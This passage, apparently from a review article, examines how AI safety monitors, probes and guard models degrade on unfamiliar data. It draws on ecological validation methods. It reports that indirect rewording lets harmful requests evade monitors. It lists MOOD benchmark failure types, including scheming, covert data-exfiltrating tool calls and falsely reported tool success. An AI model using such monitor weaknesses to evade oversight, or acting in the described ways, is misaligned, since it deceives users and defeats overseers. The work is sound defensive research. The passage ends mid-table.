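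Random splits overstate performance more when the unseen data includes whole new types of attack. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, fine-tuned a text classifier on synthetic prompts built from shared templates. With a random split, the classifier labelled every test prompt correctly, but 70.1% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When the test set used new documents, new attack wording and three types of attack withheld from training, accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for labelling every prompt malicious. The classifier caught every attack of two familiar types but only 18.2% of attacks disguised by encoding or reversing the text.

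Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief). They evaluated the probes on a held-out 20% of each training collection and on datasets from elsewhere. All three kinds of probe scored near the maximum on the held-out data and much lower on the other datasets.

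Two further comparisons lack a standard held-out baseline. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests guard models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks, which may resemble their training data, and on 145 newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, but its accuracy was 57.2 points lower on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's was only 6.5 points lower. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* reports a prompted monitor's AUC on the four sabotage settings used to choose its prompt and on reward hacking in software tasks.

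| Source and monitor | Metric | Easier test | Harder test | What is new in the harder test | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*: hallucination detector | AUC | 0.917 | 0.908 | Person asked about | Same dataset |
| Fomin: prompt-attack probe | Pooled AUC | 0.996 | 0.912 | Source dataset | Same |
| David and colleagues: prompt-attack probe | AUC | 0.998 | 0.796 (pooled) | Source dataset | Seven of the 29 datasets in the harder test |
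| David and colleagues: same probe | Recall at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 38.9% | Source dataset | Seven of the 29 datasets in the harder test |
| Akhi: prompt-injection classifier | Accuracy | 100% | 75.5% | Attack types, documents and wording | Different |
| Bajwa and Poesio: deception probe | AUC | 1.000 | 0.722 | Source datasets | Different |
| Bajwa and Poesio: high-stakes probe | AUC | 0.996 | 0.755 | Source dataset | Different |
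| Bajwa and Poesio: same high-stakes probe | Recall at 1% false positives | 94.4% | 7.3% | Source dataset | Different |
| Bajwa and Poesio: sycophancy probe | AUC | 0.975 | 0.847 | Subject (arithmetic) | Different |
| *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*: Qwen3Guard-8B | Accuracy | 91.0% | 33.8% | Newly written prompts | Different |
| *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*: prompted monitor | AUC | 0.993 | 0.939 | Tasks and kind of misbehaviour | Different |

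Averaging these drops would be meaningless because their size depends on the metric. On the same two test sets, the high-stakes probe lost 24 points of AUC but 87 points of recall.

A developer can separate some of the causes by running several splits on the same data. *Gate AI* uses a random split, a split that keeps near-duplicates together, and a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) split. Any drop between the first two measures the effect of near-duplicates, and a further drop under LODO suggests differences between sources. When one benchmark with an unusual role-playing structure was left out of training, the detector scored far lower on it than its average on the others. The headline score still comes from the random split.

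### What the gap measures

Fomin calculates both AUCs on the same prompts, so the gap cannot come from one test set being harder. The main difference is whether the probe was trained on other prompts from the same source. In studies that compare scores on different test examples, some of the drop may come from harder examples rather than unfamiliar ones.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility for prompted monitors that look for scheming, in which an AI pursues its own goals while deceiving people about them. The researchers chose prompts and models using synthetic transcripts, then tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in realistic software environments. They scored the monitors with a version of AUC that covers false positive rates up to 20%, on which random guessing gets 0.1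 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The best monitors from two synthetic collections scored 0.853 and 0.866, while a monitor tuned on 1,000 separate transcripts from the realistic environments scored 0.81.

Tuning on familiar data therefore gave no advantage, and the difficulty of the transcripts seems to be part of what limits performance. The evidence is limited because the tuning on realistic data was brief and covered only some of the environments. A prompted monitor also has far less opportunity than a trained probe to memorise the data it was developed on.

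Definitions of harm can also differ between datasets. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, a popular prompt-injection detector, had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on unseen examples from JBB-Behaviors. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. But Fomin found that the same detector catches 73.6% of jailbreaks and 0% of plain harmful requests, which contain no injection. If JBB-Behaviors consists mainly of plain requests, the detector may have failed because it is designed to detect injections. It scored 93.6% on Akhi's harder test without any training on that data.

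Like other tests that hold out large blocks of data, LODO can be slightly too pessimistic. BIPIA supplies roughly 29% of the malicious prompts in Fomin's benchmark, so the probe tested on BIPIA was trained on far fewer attacks than a probe trained on all the datasets.

A more worrying error is that the test is too easy when datasets share methods. Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. For the two datasets of plain harmful requests, accuracy averaged 71.1% when only the tested dataset was left out of training and 44.6% when both were. Under LODO, a similar dataset had stayed in the training data. But accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also left out.

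Bajwa and Poesio trained a deception probe on pairs of examples with identical answers, where only the instructions to the model differed. The probe's AUC was 0.974 on a small unseen dataset built the same way, but 0.706 on a larger one where the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed. A developer with only the small dataset would have concluded that the probe transfers well.

Fomin warns that the estimate can be wrong in either direction if the datasets do not resemble real traffic. The LODO probe raised false alarms on only 0.4% of prompts in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, so the average gap would overstate the problem for a product with similar traffic. A probe could do much worse than average when monitoring an agent that uses tools over several turns. All five of David and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged at least 97% of the harmless conversations in APIGen-MT,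 a dataset of multi-turn tool use.

LODO also does not test how well the probe resists people who adapt their attacks to it. Even in LLMail, which comes from a contest where entrants adapted their emails to get past defences, nobody revised an attack after seeing what this probe flagged.

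## Testing whether a monitor relies on surface features

Holding out a whole dataset prevents a monitor from learning clues specific to that dataset, but the monitor can still rely on clues that many datasets share. For example, if most harmful test requests state the harm bluntly and most harmless ones are about homework or office work, a monitor can do well on an unseen dataset just by spotting blunt talk of crime. It would miss a polite request for help with the same crime.

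Surface features such as wording and format can mislead any monitor. A probe can also rely on signs in the activations that the model is about to refuse. On ordinary test data, a probe that detects upcoming refusals scores almost as well as one that detects harm, because models refuse most plainly harmful requests. But a monitor is most useful when the model doesn't refuse.

One way to check whether a monitor relies on surface features is to measure how well a classifier does when given only those features, much as Ploton and colleagues gave a forest model only map coordinates. Another is to change either the surface features or the harm while keeping the other fixed.

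### Probes that learned phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of seven open-weight models. Each probe learned to separate one harmful dataset from one harmless dataset and was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. They then tested probes on three datasets absent from training and reported accuracy drops of 15 to 99 points, although some drops on Dolly, a harmless dataset, were as small as 4 points.

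The near-zero accuracies behind the largest drops all come from test sets with a single class, at a threshold fixed in training. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on it is just recall at that threshold. One probe on Gemma-3-27B scored 0.0% on HarmBench and 89.8% on Dolly, which means that it flagged none of the harmful prompts and 10.2% of the harmless ones. This is a complete failure at that threshold, but it says little about how well the probe ranks prompts. If recall is r and the false positive rate is f at one threshold, then:

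r × (1 − f) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − f × (1 − r)

The paper reports this probe's accuracy but not its AUC, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.898. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the threshold is badly placed or the ranking is bad.

The controlled experiments are better evidence of what the probes learned. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, for instance by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in "How to make a bomb". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained to separate AdvBench from ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset, wrongly flagged 79.4% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts. GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless prompts to remove the original phrasing, and the probe flagged only 4.0%. Both sets of prompts were harmless, so the difference in flagging came from the phrasing.

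Alarming words had a similar effect. The XSTest prompt set includes harmless questions with violent vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40–80% of these questions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because each probe was trained on just one harmful and one harmless dataset, and phrasing was enough to tell them apart. The scores also suggest that many of the rewritten prompts came from the probe's own training data, which would make the probe more likely to flag them. When the researchers asked three of the language models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. These models could therefore recognise harm, even though the probes had learned something else.

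### Comparing a monitor with a simple text classifier

A simple text baseline is a classifier trained on the same examples as the monitor, using only their words. It often uses TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to rarer ones. If the baseline does as well as the monitor on a test, that test provides no evidence that the monitor uses anything more than word choice.

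Wang and colleagues used a similar word-counting method, naive Bayes, on their in-distribution tests. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. This shows that the tests were easy, but not that the probes worked by counting words, since two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons.

The comparison is more informative on unseen data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used LODO to compare a probe with a TF-IDF classifier on eleven datasets. Both had an average AUC of 0.728, but their scores differed widely on individual datasets. The probe scored 0.783 on regulatory cases, compared with 0.523 for the text classifier, but only 0.549 on legal questions, where the text classifier scored 0.865. A developer should therefore compare the two on each dataset separately.

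A text baseline can also show that a benchmark is unsuitable. Sadhu and colleagues examined seven public benchmarks for detecting violations of written rules. On four of them, a classifier without access to the rules had an AUC of roughly 0.9 or higher. The researchers then deleted or replaced the rules given to monitors and found that accuracy did not change. One guard model flagged a company for keeping personal data for 400 days under a 90-day limit, and still flagged it when the rule was missing. Some of the guard models cannot read a custom rule, so they failed as expected. Another did read the rules and cited the position of the right clause more than 90% of the time, but its verdicts barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one.

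### Rewording requests without changing the harm

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests. Two language models and two people checked that the intent stayed the same. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. The second column below shows how many requests the monitored model, Gemma-4-31B, answered at least once in eight attempts.

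| Wording | Answered by the model | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by Qwen3Guard | Flagged by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 12 (2%) | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Direct | 71 (11%) | 77% | 89% | 79% |
| Indirect | 340 (53%) | 15% | 40% | 43% |

Softer wording made the model more likely to answer and the monitors less likely to flag the request, so the model's refusals and the monitors tended to fail on the same requests. Among indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those the model refused but only 4% of those it answered. Across all seven monitors, recall on indirect requests was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high when the model refused as when it answered. When two monitors were paired so that either one could flag a request, no pair did better than the best single monitor at the same overall false positive rate.

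To check whether indirect requests are simply milder, Karne had the model's answers graded against the original request. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, 86% led to at least one answer that both automated graders considered harmful.

Harmless requests need rewording too. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of harmful requests, its recall on indirect requests that the model answers rose from 24% to 98%. But it flagged 16.1% of harmless requests with indirect wording, up from 0.6%, because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. When the training data also included reworded harmless requests, it flagged 1.1% of the harmless indirect requests, and recall was still 89%. A test that reworded only harmful requests would have favoured the first fine-tuned model and missed the rise in false positives.

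Developers can look for such shortcuts in the training data before testing. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited the replies to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a training set for guard models. All 10,651 refusals were labeled "unharmful". That label is correct for a reply that only refuses, but a reply can contain both refusal language and harmful content. The researchers found that refusal language could change guard models' verdicts on otherwise identical harmful replies, and that the effect was largest in a model trained on this dataset.

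### Matched harmless versions

A matched test pairs a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and with similar phrasing. Schwarz (2026) collected 450 such pairs in *The Entanglement Wall*. One request might ask for help deploying malware, while its harmless counterpart asks for help analysing the same malware during an authorised investigation.

Schwarz trained probes on five language models, using AdvBench and Alpaca. Their AUCs were 0.996–0.999 on ordinary test data but 0.701–0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs, each of which matches a harmful request with a similar harmless one. At thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the probes flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests in the pairs and 69–99% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words, so a monitor can pass that kind of test and still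 fail on matched requests.

The probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless twin in 83–93% of pairs. Their scores therefore contained some information about harm, but they varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. By contrast, three other kinds of classifier trained on the same activations flagged at most 21% of the harmless twins but caught only 20–67% of the harmful requests.

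TF-IDF classifiers did much worse than the probes on the pairs, with AUCs of 0.535 to 0.567, so word frequencies alone do not explain the probes' scores. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs instead, their AUCs on held-out pairs were between 0.980 and 0.995. The activations already contained the relevant information, but probes could fit the original training data without using it. But a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same pairs had an AUC of 0.955. The paired texts evidently still differed in wording, so even a near-perfect score on them doesn't prove that a monitor detects harm itself.

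The choice of harmless examples matters across languages too. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that harm detection transferred almost perfectly to other languages when the harmless prompts were obviously harmless. When the harmless prompts were harder to tell from harmful ones, performance fell sharply, most of all in languages with little available text.

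### Comparing monitors at an equal false alarm rate

A monitor can always catch more harmful prompts by flagging more of everything, so a high catch rate can be misleading. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026), a probe with its threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts caught 79% of the jailbreak-style harmful prompts that the model answered. But at the same threshold it flagged 35% of harmless prompts with unusual or alarming wording, while the typical model refused only 4.5% of them.

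The researchers tested 15 language models with 38 activation-based "readers", each a combination of a method, a training set and a position in the text. Their test set has 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful ones use slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics. The harmless ones either use the same jailbreak tactics or contain alarming words.

For a fair comparison, each model's refusals were treated as a monitor's flags. If a model refused 24 of the 536 harmless prompts, the monitor's threshold was set so that it also flagged 24, and the two were then compared on how many harmful prompts they caught. With so few false alarms, the threshold is imprecise for any single model, but the table gives medians over all 15 models.

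| Monitor | Training examples per class | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% |
| Original Latent Guard, end of request | 100 | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 2,000 | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 2,000 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 2,000 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 2,000 | 0.79 | 32.7% |
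| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 100 | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Separately trained | 0.81 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard, an earlier monitor, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. It is meant to detect harm even when the model is willing to answer. The TF-IDF classifier ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models. The classifier had 20 times as much training data, but giving Latent Guard the same amount raised its median AUC only from 0.62 to 0.65. All the activation monitors had AUCs of at least 0.998 on familiar prompts, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

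The linear probe did better than TF-IDF but only about as well as a classifier using sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text from a separate, smaller model. On persuasive requests, however, the probe's AUC was 0.11 higher. So probes don't always just count words, although the benefit of using activations was small overall.

Rewording requests hurt Llama Guard 3's decisions at its normal threshold far more than its ranking of the requests. No kind of rewording lowered its AUC by more than 0.03, but when requests it had flagged in plain form were reworded to be persuasive, it flagged only 11% of them at that threshold.

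### Independence from the model's own refusal

A monitor is independent of the model's behaviour if its score depends on the request and not on whether the model plans to refuse. A probe that detects planned refusals is a poor backup for the refusals themselves, because any argument that persuades the model to answer will also lower the probe's score.

Mishra and colleagues measured independence using prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let a be the AUC with which A's monitor separates the prompts A refused from those A answered, and b the same for B's monitor and B's refusals. Then:

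dependence = a + b − 1

If both monitors give identical scores to identical prompts, as a text-only classifier would, then b must equal 1 − a and the dependence is 0. With a = 0.70, for example, b is 0.30. If each monitor follows its own model's decisions, both AUCs will be above 0.5. AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75, for example, give a dependence of 0.45. On the reworded prompts, the probability that the model's reply will begin with typical refusal wording had a dependence of 0.49.

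The original Latent Guard takes its reading at the end of the user's request, where its dependence was only 0.05. At the matched false alarm rate, it caught clearly fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusal in 13 of the 15 models, and clearly more in none. When the same method took its reading just before the reply, its dependence was 0.42, and it caught clearly more harmful prompts than the refusal did in 12 models.

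Among the other readers, too, the ones that detected more harm than the model's refusals were those that tracked its decision to refuse. Readers with a dependence of 0.25 or more typically outperformed the refusals by 4 to 10 percentage points, while those at 0.18 or below gained at most 3 points.

Part of their advantage also came from the researchers' use of stock phrases to identify refusals. In a check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words, so a reader could gain credit for detecting a refusal that the search had missed.

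This comparison treats the monitor as a replacement for the model's refusals, but developers normally use both, so recall on harmful prompts that the model answers is more relevant. That recall was 18% for Latent Guard just before the reply and 19% for Llama Guard 3. Both figures include many replies that were counted as answers but were not harmful.

### Harmful requests and harmful behaviour

*Latent Safety Probes*, a November 2026 audit by Li, Yang and colleagues, found that a probe's success at detecting harmful requests does not show that it can predict harmful behaviour, because the correct answers to the two tasks can differ. In one example, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe trained to detect harmful requests correctly gave a high score of 0.998, and one trained to predict unsafe replies correctly gave a low score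 of 0.069.

In the audit's main comparison, probes had an average AUC of 0.98 for harmful requests and 0.83 for unsafe behaviour. Their apparent advantage depended on the baseline. They beat a search for 16 refusal patterns by about 0.40, but against the best guard model for each target, they were ahead by 0.018 on requests and behind by 0.010 on behaviour.

Shortcuts can also come from features other than the text, such as reply length. In a test with different conversational personas, reply length alone predicted the outcome on Llama with an AUC of 0.995, while the probe scored 0.728. The probe beat reply length on only one of four models.

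The main comparison also had data leaks. Some prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the label, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. Li and colleagues therefore ran a separate study that fixed the numbering, kept all copies of a request in either the training or the test data, and trained new probes directly on labels for the model's replies. The AUC was 0.983 on Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 on three other models. Among harmful requests only, it was 0.973 on Llama, so the probe had not merely learned to recognise harmful requests. This is good evidence that the probes can predict behaviour on new requests of the same general kind, but not that they would work in a new deployment. The labels also came from other language models rather than people.

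The October study treats a monitor's dependence on the model's behaviour as a weakness, while the November audit requires it, because the two monitors have different purposes. A backup for the model's refusals should give a harmful request a high score whatever the model plans to do. A predictor of unsafe replies should give the same request a low score if the model will refuse it. A developer has to decide between these purposes before choosing the test labels.

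### What each test can rule out

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text baseline | Word frequencies as the full explanation, if the monitor clearly does better | Format, length, subtler style and planned refusals |
| Rewording with the label kept | Strong reliance on the features that changed | Features that stayed the same, and rewrites that alter the intent |
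| Matched harmless versions | Reliance on topic or alarming words alone | Small differences in wording between the twins |
| Equal false alarm rate | An advantage that comes only from flagging more | The false alarm rate on other kinds of harmless traffic |
| Disagreements between models | Strong dependence on one model's decision to refuse | Refusal tendencies that all the models share |
| Labels for the model's replies | Mere recognition of harmful requests, if the test also compares replies within that group | Mistakes in the labels, and behaviour in other settings |

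When a monitor does no better than a text baseline, the test set may simply be too easy to separate them. Testing on versions of the examples matched on surface features would help to show whether the monitor has learned anything more.

These studies used requests, conversations and written cases, not transcripts of agents at work. For an agent monitor, a matched pair might show the same file deletion with and without the user's permission. A developer could build such pairs in a tool environment held out from training, so that one test covers both unfamiliar tools and misleading surface features.

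## Measuring distance from the training data and detecting new kinds of failure

Held-out blocks and matched pairs show how a monitor does in the new contexts that its developer thought to build. In use, the monitor will also score inputs stranger than any of those, and users can't tell from a score alone that it may be meaningless. Ecologists have measured how models lose accuracy on inputs further from their training data, and they have a method for marking where a model's test results stop applying. AI researchers have tried something similar with novelty detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data whether or not they look harmful.

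### How accuracy falls with distance

Roberts and colleagues studied this decline for Douglas-fir, a conifer of western North America. They trained random forests on climate data from 1961–1990 and records of where the tree does and doesn't grow. They split the data randomly, by checkerboards with squares of various sizes, and by climate regardless of location. They also used buffered leave-one-out, with buffers of 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 km.

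Across the splits, AUC fell as the test sites got farther from the training sites, whether distance was measured in kilometres or in climate. It fell much further with large spatial blocks than with blocks based on climate alone, which can put neighbouring sites on opposite sides of the split.

The model's residuals were correlated only up to about 220 km, but AUC kept falling at much larger distances, so blocks just wider than 220 km would not have been large enough. Differences in climate had only a moderate effect and probably don't explain the continued fall. Roberts and colleagues think it more likely that the tree's circumstances change from region to region, through different competitors, diseases and local genetic adaptations. The model had no data on these, but it could use climate as a local stand-in for them. That would also have hidden the problem from the residuals, as in the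 central African forest study.

A monitor's score could keep falling even after its developer removes every template and near-duplicate shared between the training and test data. Tools, users' habits and rules about what counts as harm vary between deployments, and the monitor may have learned proxies for them that work only in the deployments it was trained on.

### The forecast horizon

*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) summarises this kind of decline in one number, the forecast horizon. This is the distance from the data at which a model's performance drops below the lowest useful level. The distance can be in kilometres, years, degrees of warming or any other measure of how far the prediction is from the data.

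In one example, Petchey and colleagues use a survey of North American birds and the very simple forecast that another place has the same mix of species as this one. The correlation between the two places fell below 0.7 at just over 600 km, so that is the horizon if 0.7 is the minimum. They chose this minimum arbitrarily for illustration, but recommend that the people who will use a practical forecast help to set its minimum.

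Roberts and colleagues suggest estimating the horizon by repeating blocked cross-validation with blocks of different sizes. The same method could work for a monitor, using categories instead of kilometres. In the invented example with 12 datasets, recall was 92% on new tasks, 76% when the tools were also new, and 50% when the monitored model was new too. If the developer needs recall of at least 70%, the monitor is good enough for new tasks and tools, but not if the model is also new. Categories are a cruder measure than kilometres, and the result could depend on which tool is held out.

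Accuracy doesn't always fall with distance. Petchey and colleagues also predicted which introduced plants the native moths and butterflies of central Europe would feed on, and AUC was higher for plants only distantly related to the insects' known food plants. Many of these insects eat plants from roughly one family, so it is easier to predict that they will ignore a plant from a different family than to predict which close relatives they will accept. Similarly, a monitor might catch a blatant attack through an unfamiliar tool more easily than a subtle one through a familiar tool. Developers therefore need to measure how performance changes with distance.

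### The area of applicability

A forecast horizon describes a model's average performance at a given distance. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose a check for each individual prediction. They calculate a "dissimilarity index" in four steps:

1. Put all the input variables on the same scale, by subtracting each variable's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
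2. Multiply each variable by its importance to the model, so that variables the model hardly uses count for little.
3. Measure the straight-line distance from the new point to the nearest training point.
4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training points.

With z_j(a) for the scaled value of variable j at point a, and w_j for the variable's importance, the distance between points a and b is:

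d(a, b) = √( sum over all variables j of [ w_j × (z_j(a) − z_j(b)) ]² )

and the index for a new point k is:

DI(k) = (distance from k to its nearest training point) / (average distance between training points)

An index of 0 means the new point has the same input values as some training point. An index above 1 means the new point is further from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average. In one illustration, the nearest training point is 114.05 units away and the average distance between training points is 124.1, so the index is 0.92.

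The cut-off comes from cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma also calculate the index for every training point, but measure the distance only to points in other folds. They discard outliers (values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile) and use the highest remaining value as the cut-off. The "area of applicability" is everywhere the index is at or below the cut-off. Cross-validation tested the model only up to that distance, so its score is not evidence of how well the model performs further away.

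They tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. Inside the area of applicability, the true error matched the cross-validation error on average. Outside the area, the true error was considerably larger. In the simulation they describe in most detail, the variable ranges from 0 to 1 and the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

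The size of the area depends on the type of cross-validation. With clustered training data, random cross-validation gave an estimated error of 0.019 but an area that left out most of Europe. Holding out whole clusters gave a higher estimate, 0.036, and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so both estimates were roughly right for the places they covered. By this reasoning, a score from a random split is roughly right, but only for very few of the cases people care about.

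The index is less reliable for ranking predictions within the area. Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate the error at each location, and these estimates accounted for only 21% of the variation in the true error, averaged over the simulations. They also describe the area as a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee. A single unusual training point can make a whole neighbourhood of conditions look familiar. Schumacher (2024) addresses this weakness by counting how many similar training points support each prediction.

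None of these ecologists applied the method to AI monitors, where the second step could hide new kinds of failure. Suppose that a monitor ignores whether a tool call succeeded, because every call in its training data did. That feature then has an importance of zero, so a failed call adds nothing to the distance. The index would treat the transcript as familiar even though the monitor never learned to judge failed calls. A developer who wants to find new kinds of failure may do better to leave out the weights, though the index would then flag many differences that don't matter.

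### What distance misses

Distance measures whether the inputs have changed, but a monitor can also fail because the correct label for the same input has changed. For example, an agent that emails a customer list to an outside address may be doing its job at one company and leaking data at another. The transcripts could be nearly identical, so no measure of distance between them would reveal the problem. Roberts and colleagues warn that modellers may be unable to detect such changes and that blocked cross-validation does not address them.

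A study of maples shows that similar conditions can be misleading. *Relating Habitat Suitability and Survival Rates in a Phylogenetic Framework* (Kim, Hitchmough et al., 2025) trained models on the native ranges of three East Asian maples, used them to predict how well each species would do in the UK, and compared the predictions with survival in botanic gardens. The species' survival ranked in the reverse order of what similarity suggested. *Acer davidii* grows in conditions much like those of maples native to Europe, and the model rated the UK as highly suitable for it, but it had the lowest survival rate. *Acer pictum* grows in conditions that overlap little with those of the native maples, and the model rated most of the UK as unsuitable for it, yet it survived best, about as well as the native species. Three species are too few to establish a general pattern, and gardeners protect trees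 from some of the competition they would face in the wild.

Probes can fail in a comparable way. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separable in the activations when the probe's training data came from the same source as the answers. The separation weakened when that source was missing from training, and mostly disappeared when the training data came from a different task. New probes trained on each source separately still performed well, so the activations still contained the information, but their relationship to correctness had changed. The effect was strongest for datasets with long answers.

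Comparing probes can reveal such a change more directly than comparing inputs. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares the directions that truthfulness probes learn in different domains. Ordinary cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two directions, was near zero for most pairs of domains and did not distinguish a pair that transferred well (AUC 0.99) from one that transferred badly (AUC 0.60). A version that accounts for how activations vary in the test data did predict transfer. However, the comparison requires a second probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, and a developer who has those labels can test the first probe on them directly.

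### The MOOD benchmark

MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), which Feng and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether monitors can catch kinds of failure absent from their training data. The researchers could not simply test existing guard models. Developers train these models on huge safety datasets, so finding several kinds of failure new to all of them would be a research project in itself. These failures would also probably enter the next generation's training data, and the benchmark would soon be out of date.

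They therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately restricted dataset, made up of HH-RLHF prompts that a language model had answered with varying degrees of harmful intent. They then tested the guard models on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of this dataset:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for instance by encoding it, and the assistant answers.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a nonexistent tool exists or that a failed tool call worked.
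- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to somebody else.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test or plans to harm the user unnoticed.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user and endorses false or dangerous beliefs.
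- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

In the first four, the prompts are unlike those in the training data. In the last three, the prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, and only the replies are new.

The base models may have read about all of these failures in pretraining. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn which behaviour counts as harmful mainly from later training. The guard models' low recall supports this, although it doesn't show that pretraining had no effect.

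A benchmark for detecting new kinds of failure is only useful if those failures are absent from the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a novelty-detection benchmark whose "unseen" test set included a class from the training data. The detector's AUC was 0.326, which means it usually rated the supposedly new examples as more familiar than the familiar ones. Correcting the test raised the AUC to 0.911.

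To check for this, Feng and colleagues wrote a description of what makes each test set new and had a language model look for matches in samples of the training and test data. Between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations matched. In the training data, most match rates were below 1%, but the rate for controlling replies was 7.8% in the guard models' training set. The researchers attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the checking model. That may be right, but the guard model also caught controlling replies more often than any other withheld type, so they may have been less new than the others. The researchers also found that length and reading level overlapped heavily between the training and test sets, so neither can be used to identify the new failures.

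The researchers set a separate threshold for each monitoring method so that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceed it. Every method therefore has the same false alarm rate on familiar conversations, but this doesn't limit false alarms on unfamiliar ones.

With Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, as the base model, the guard model had an average recall of 38.8% across all eight unsafe test sets, including the familiar one. Over the seven withheld types alone, the average was 31.3%. The guard model caught none of the 1,998 examples of insecure code.

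### Adding novelty detectors

Feng and colleagues then combined the guard model with several novelty detectors, two of which improved recall the most.

The first measures perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. The researchers trained a model to predict safe conversations token by token. If it gives a token a probability of 1 in 20, that token's perplexity is 20. A conversation's novelty score is the average perplexity of its tokens. This works well for sycophantic replies, where many of the tokens are unexpected praise, but badly when only a few tokens are unusual, as may happen in a false report that a tool call succeeded. If 495 tokens have a perplexity of 5 and five have a perplexity of 50, the average is 5.45, barely higher than for an ordinary conversation.

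The second detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations are from the average for safe training conversations, after allowing for how much those activations normally vary. With x for the new activations, μ for the average and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary and vary together:

distance = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

In the simplest case, where activations vary independently, this amounts to counting standard deviations. A difference of 2 is half a standard deviation in a direction where safe conversations have a standard deviation of 4, but four standard deviations in a direction where they have a standard deviation of 0.5.

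The two kinds of score have very different scales, so the researchers combined them with a weight λ:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar failures, and did not use the withheld failures to set it. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5 (these numbers are invented). An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 scores −4 + 0.1 × 60 = 2 and passes. A strange conversation with the same guard score and a distance of 100 scores −4 + 0.1 × 100 = 6, so the monitor flags it even though the guard model classifies it as safe.

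These are the results for each type of failure:

| Type of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
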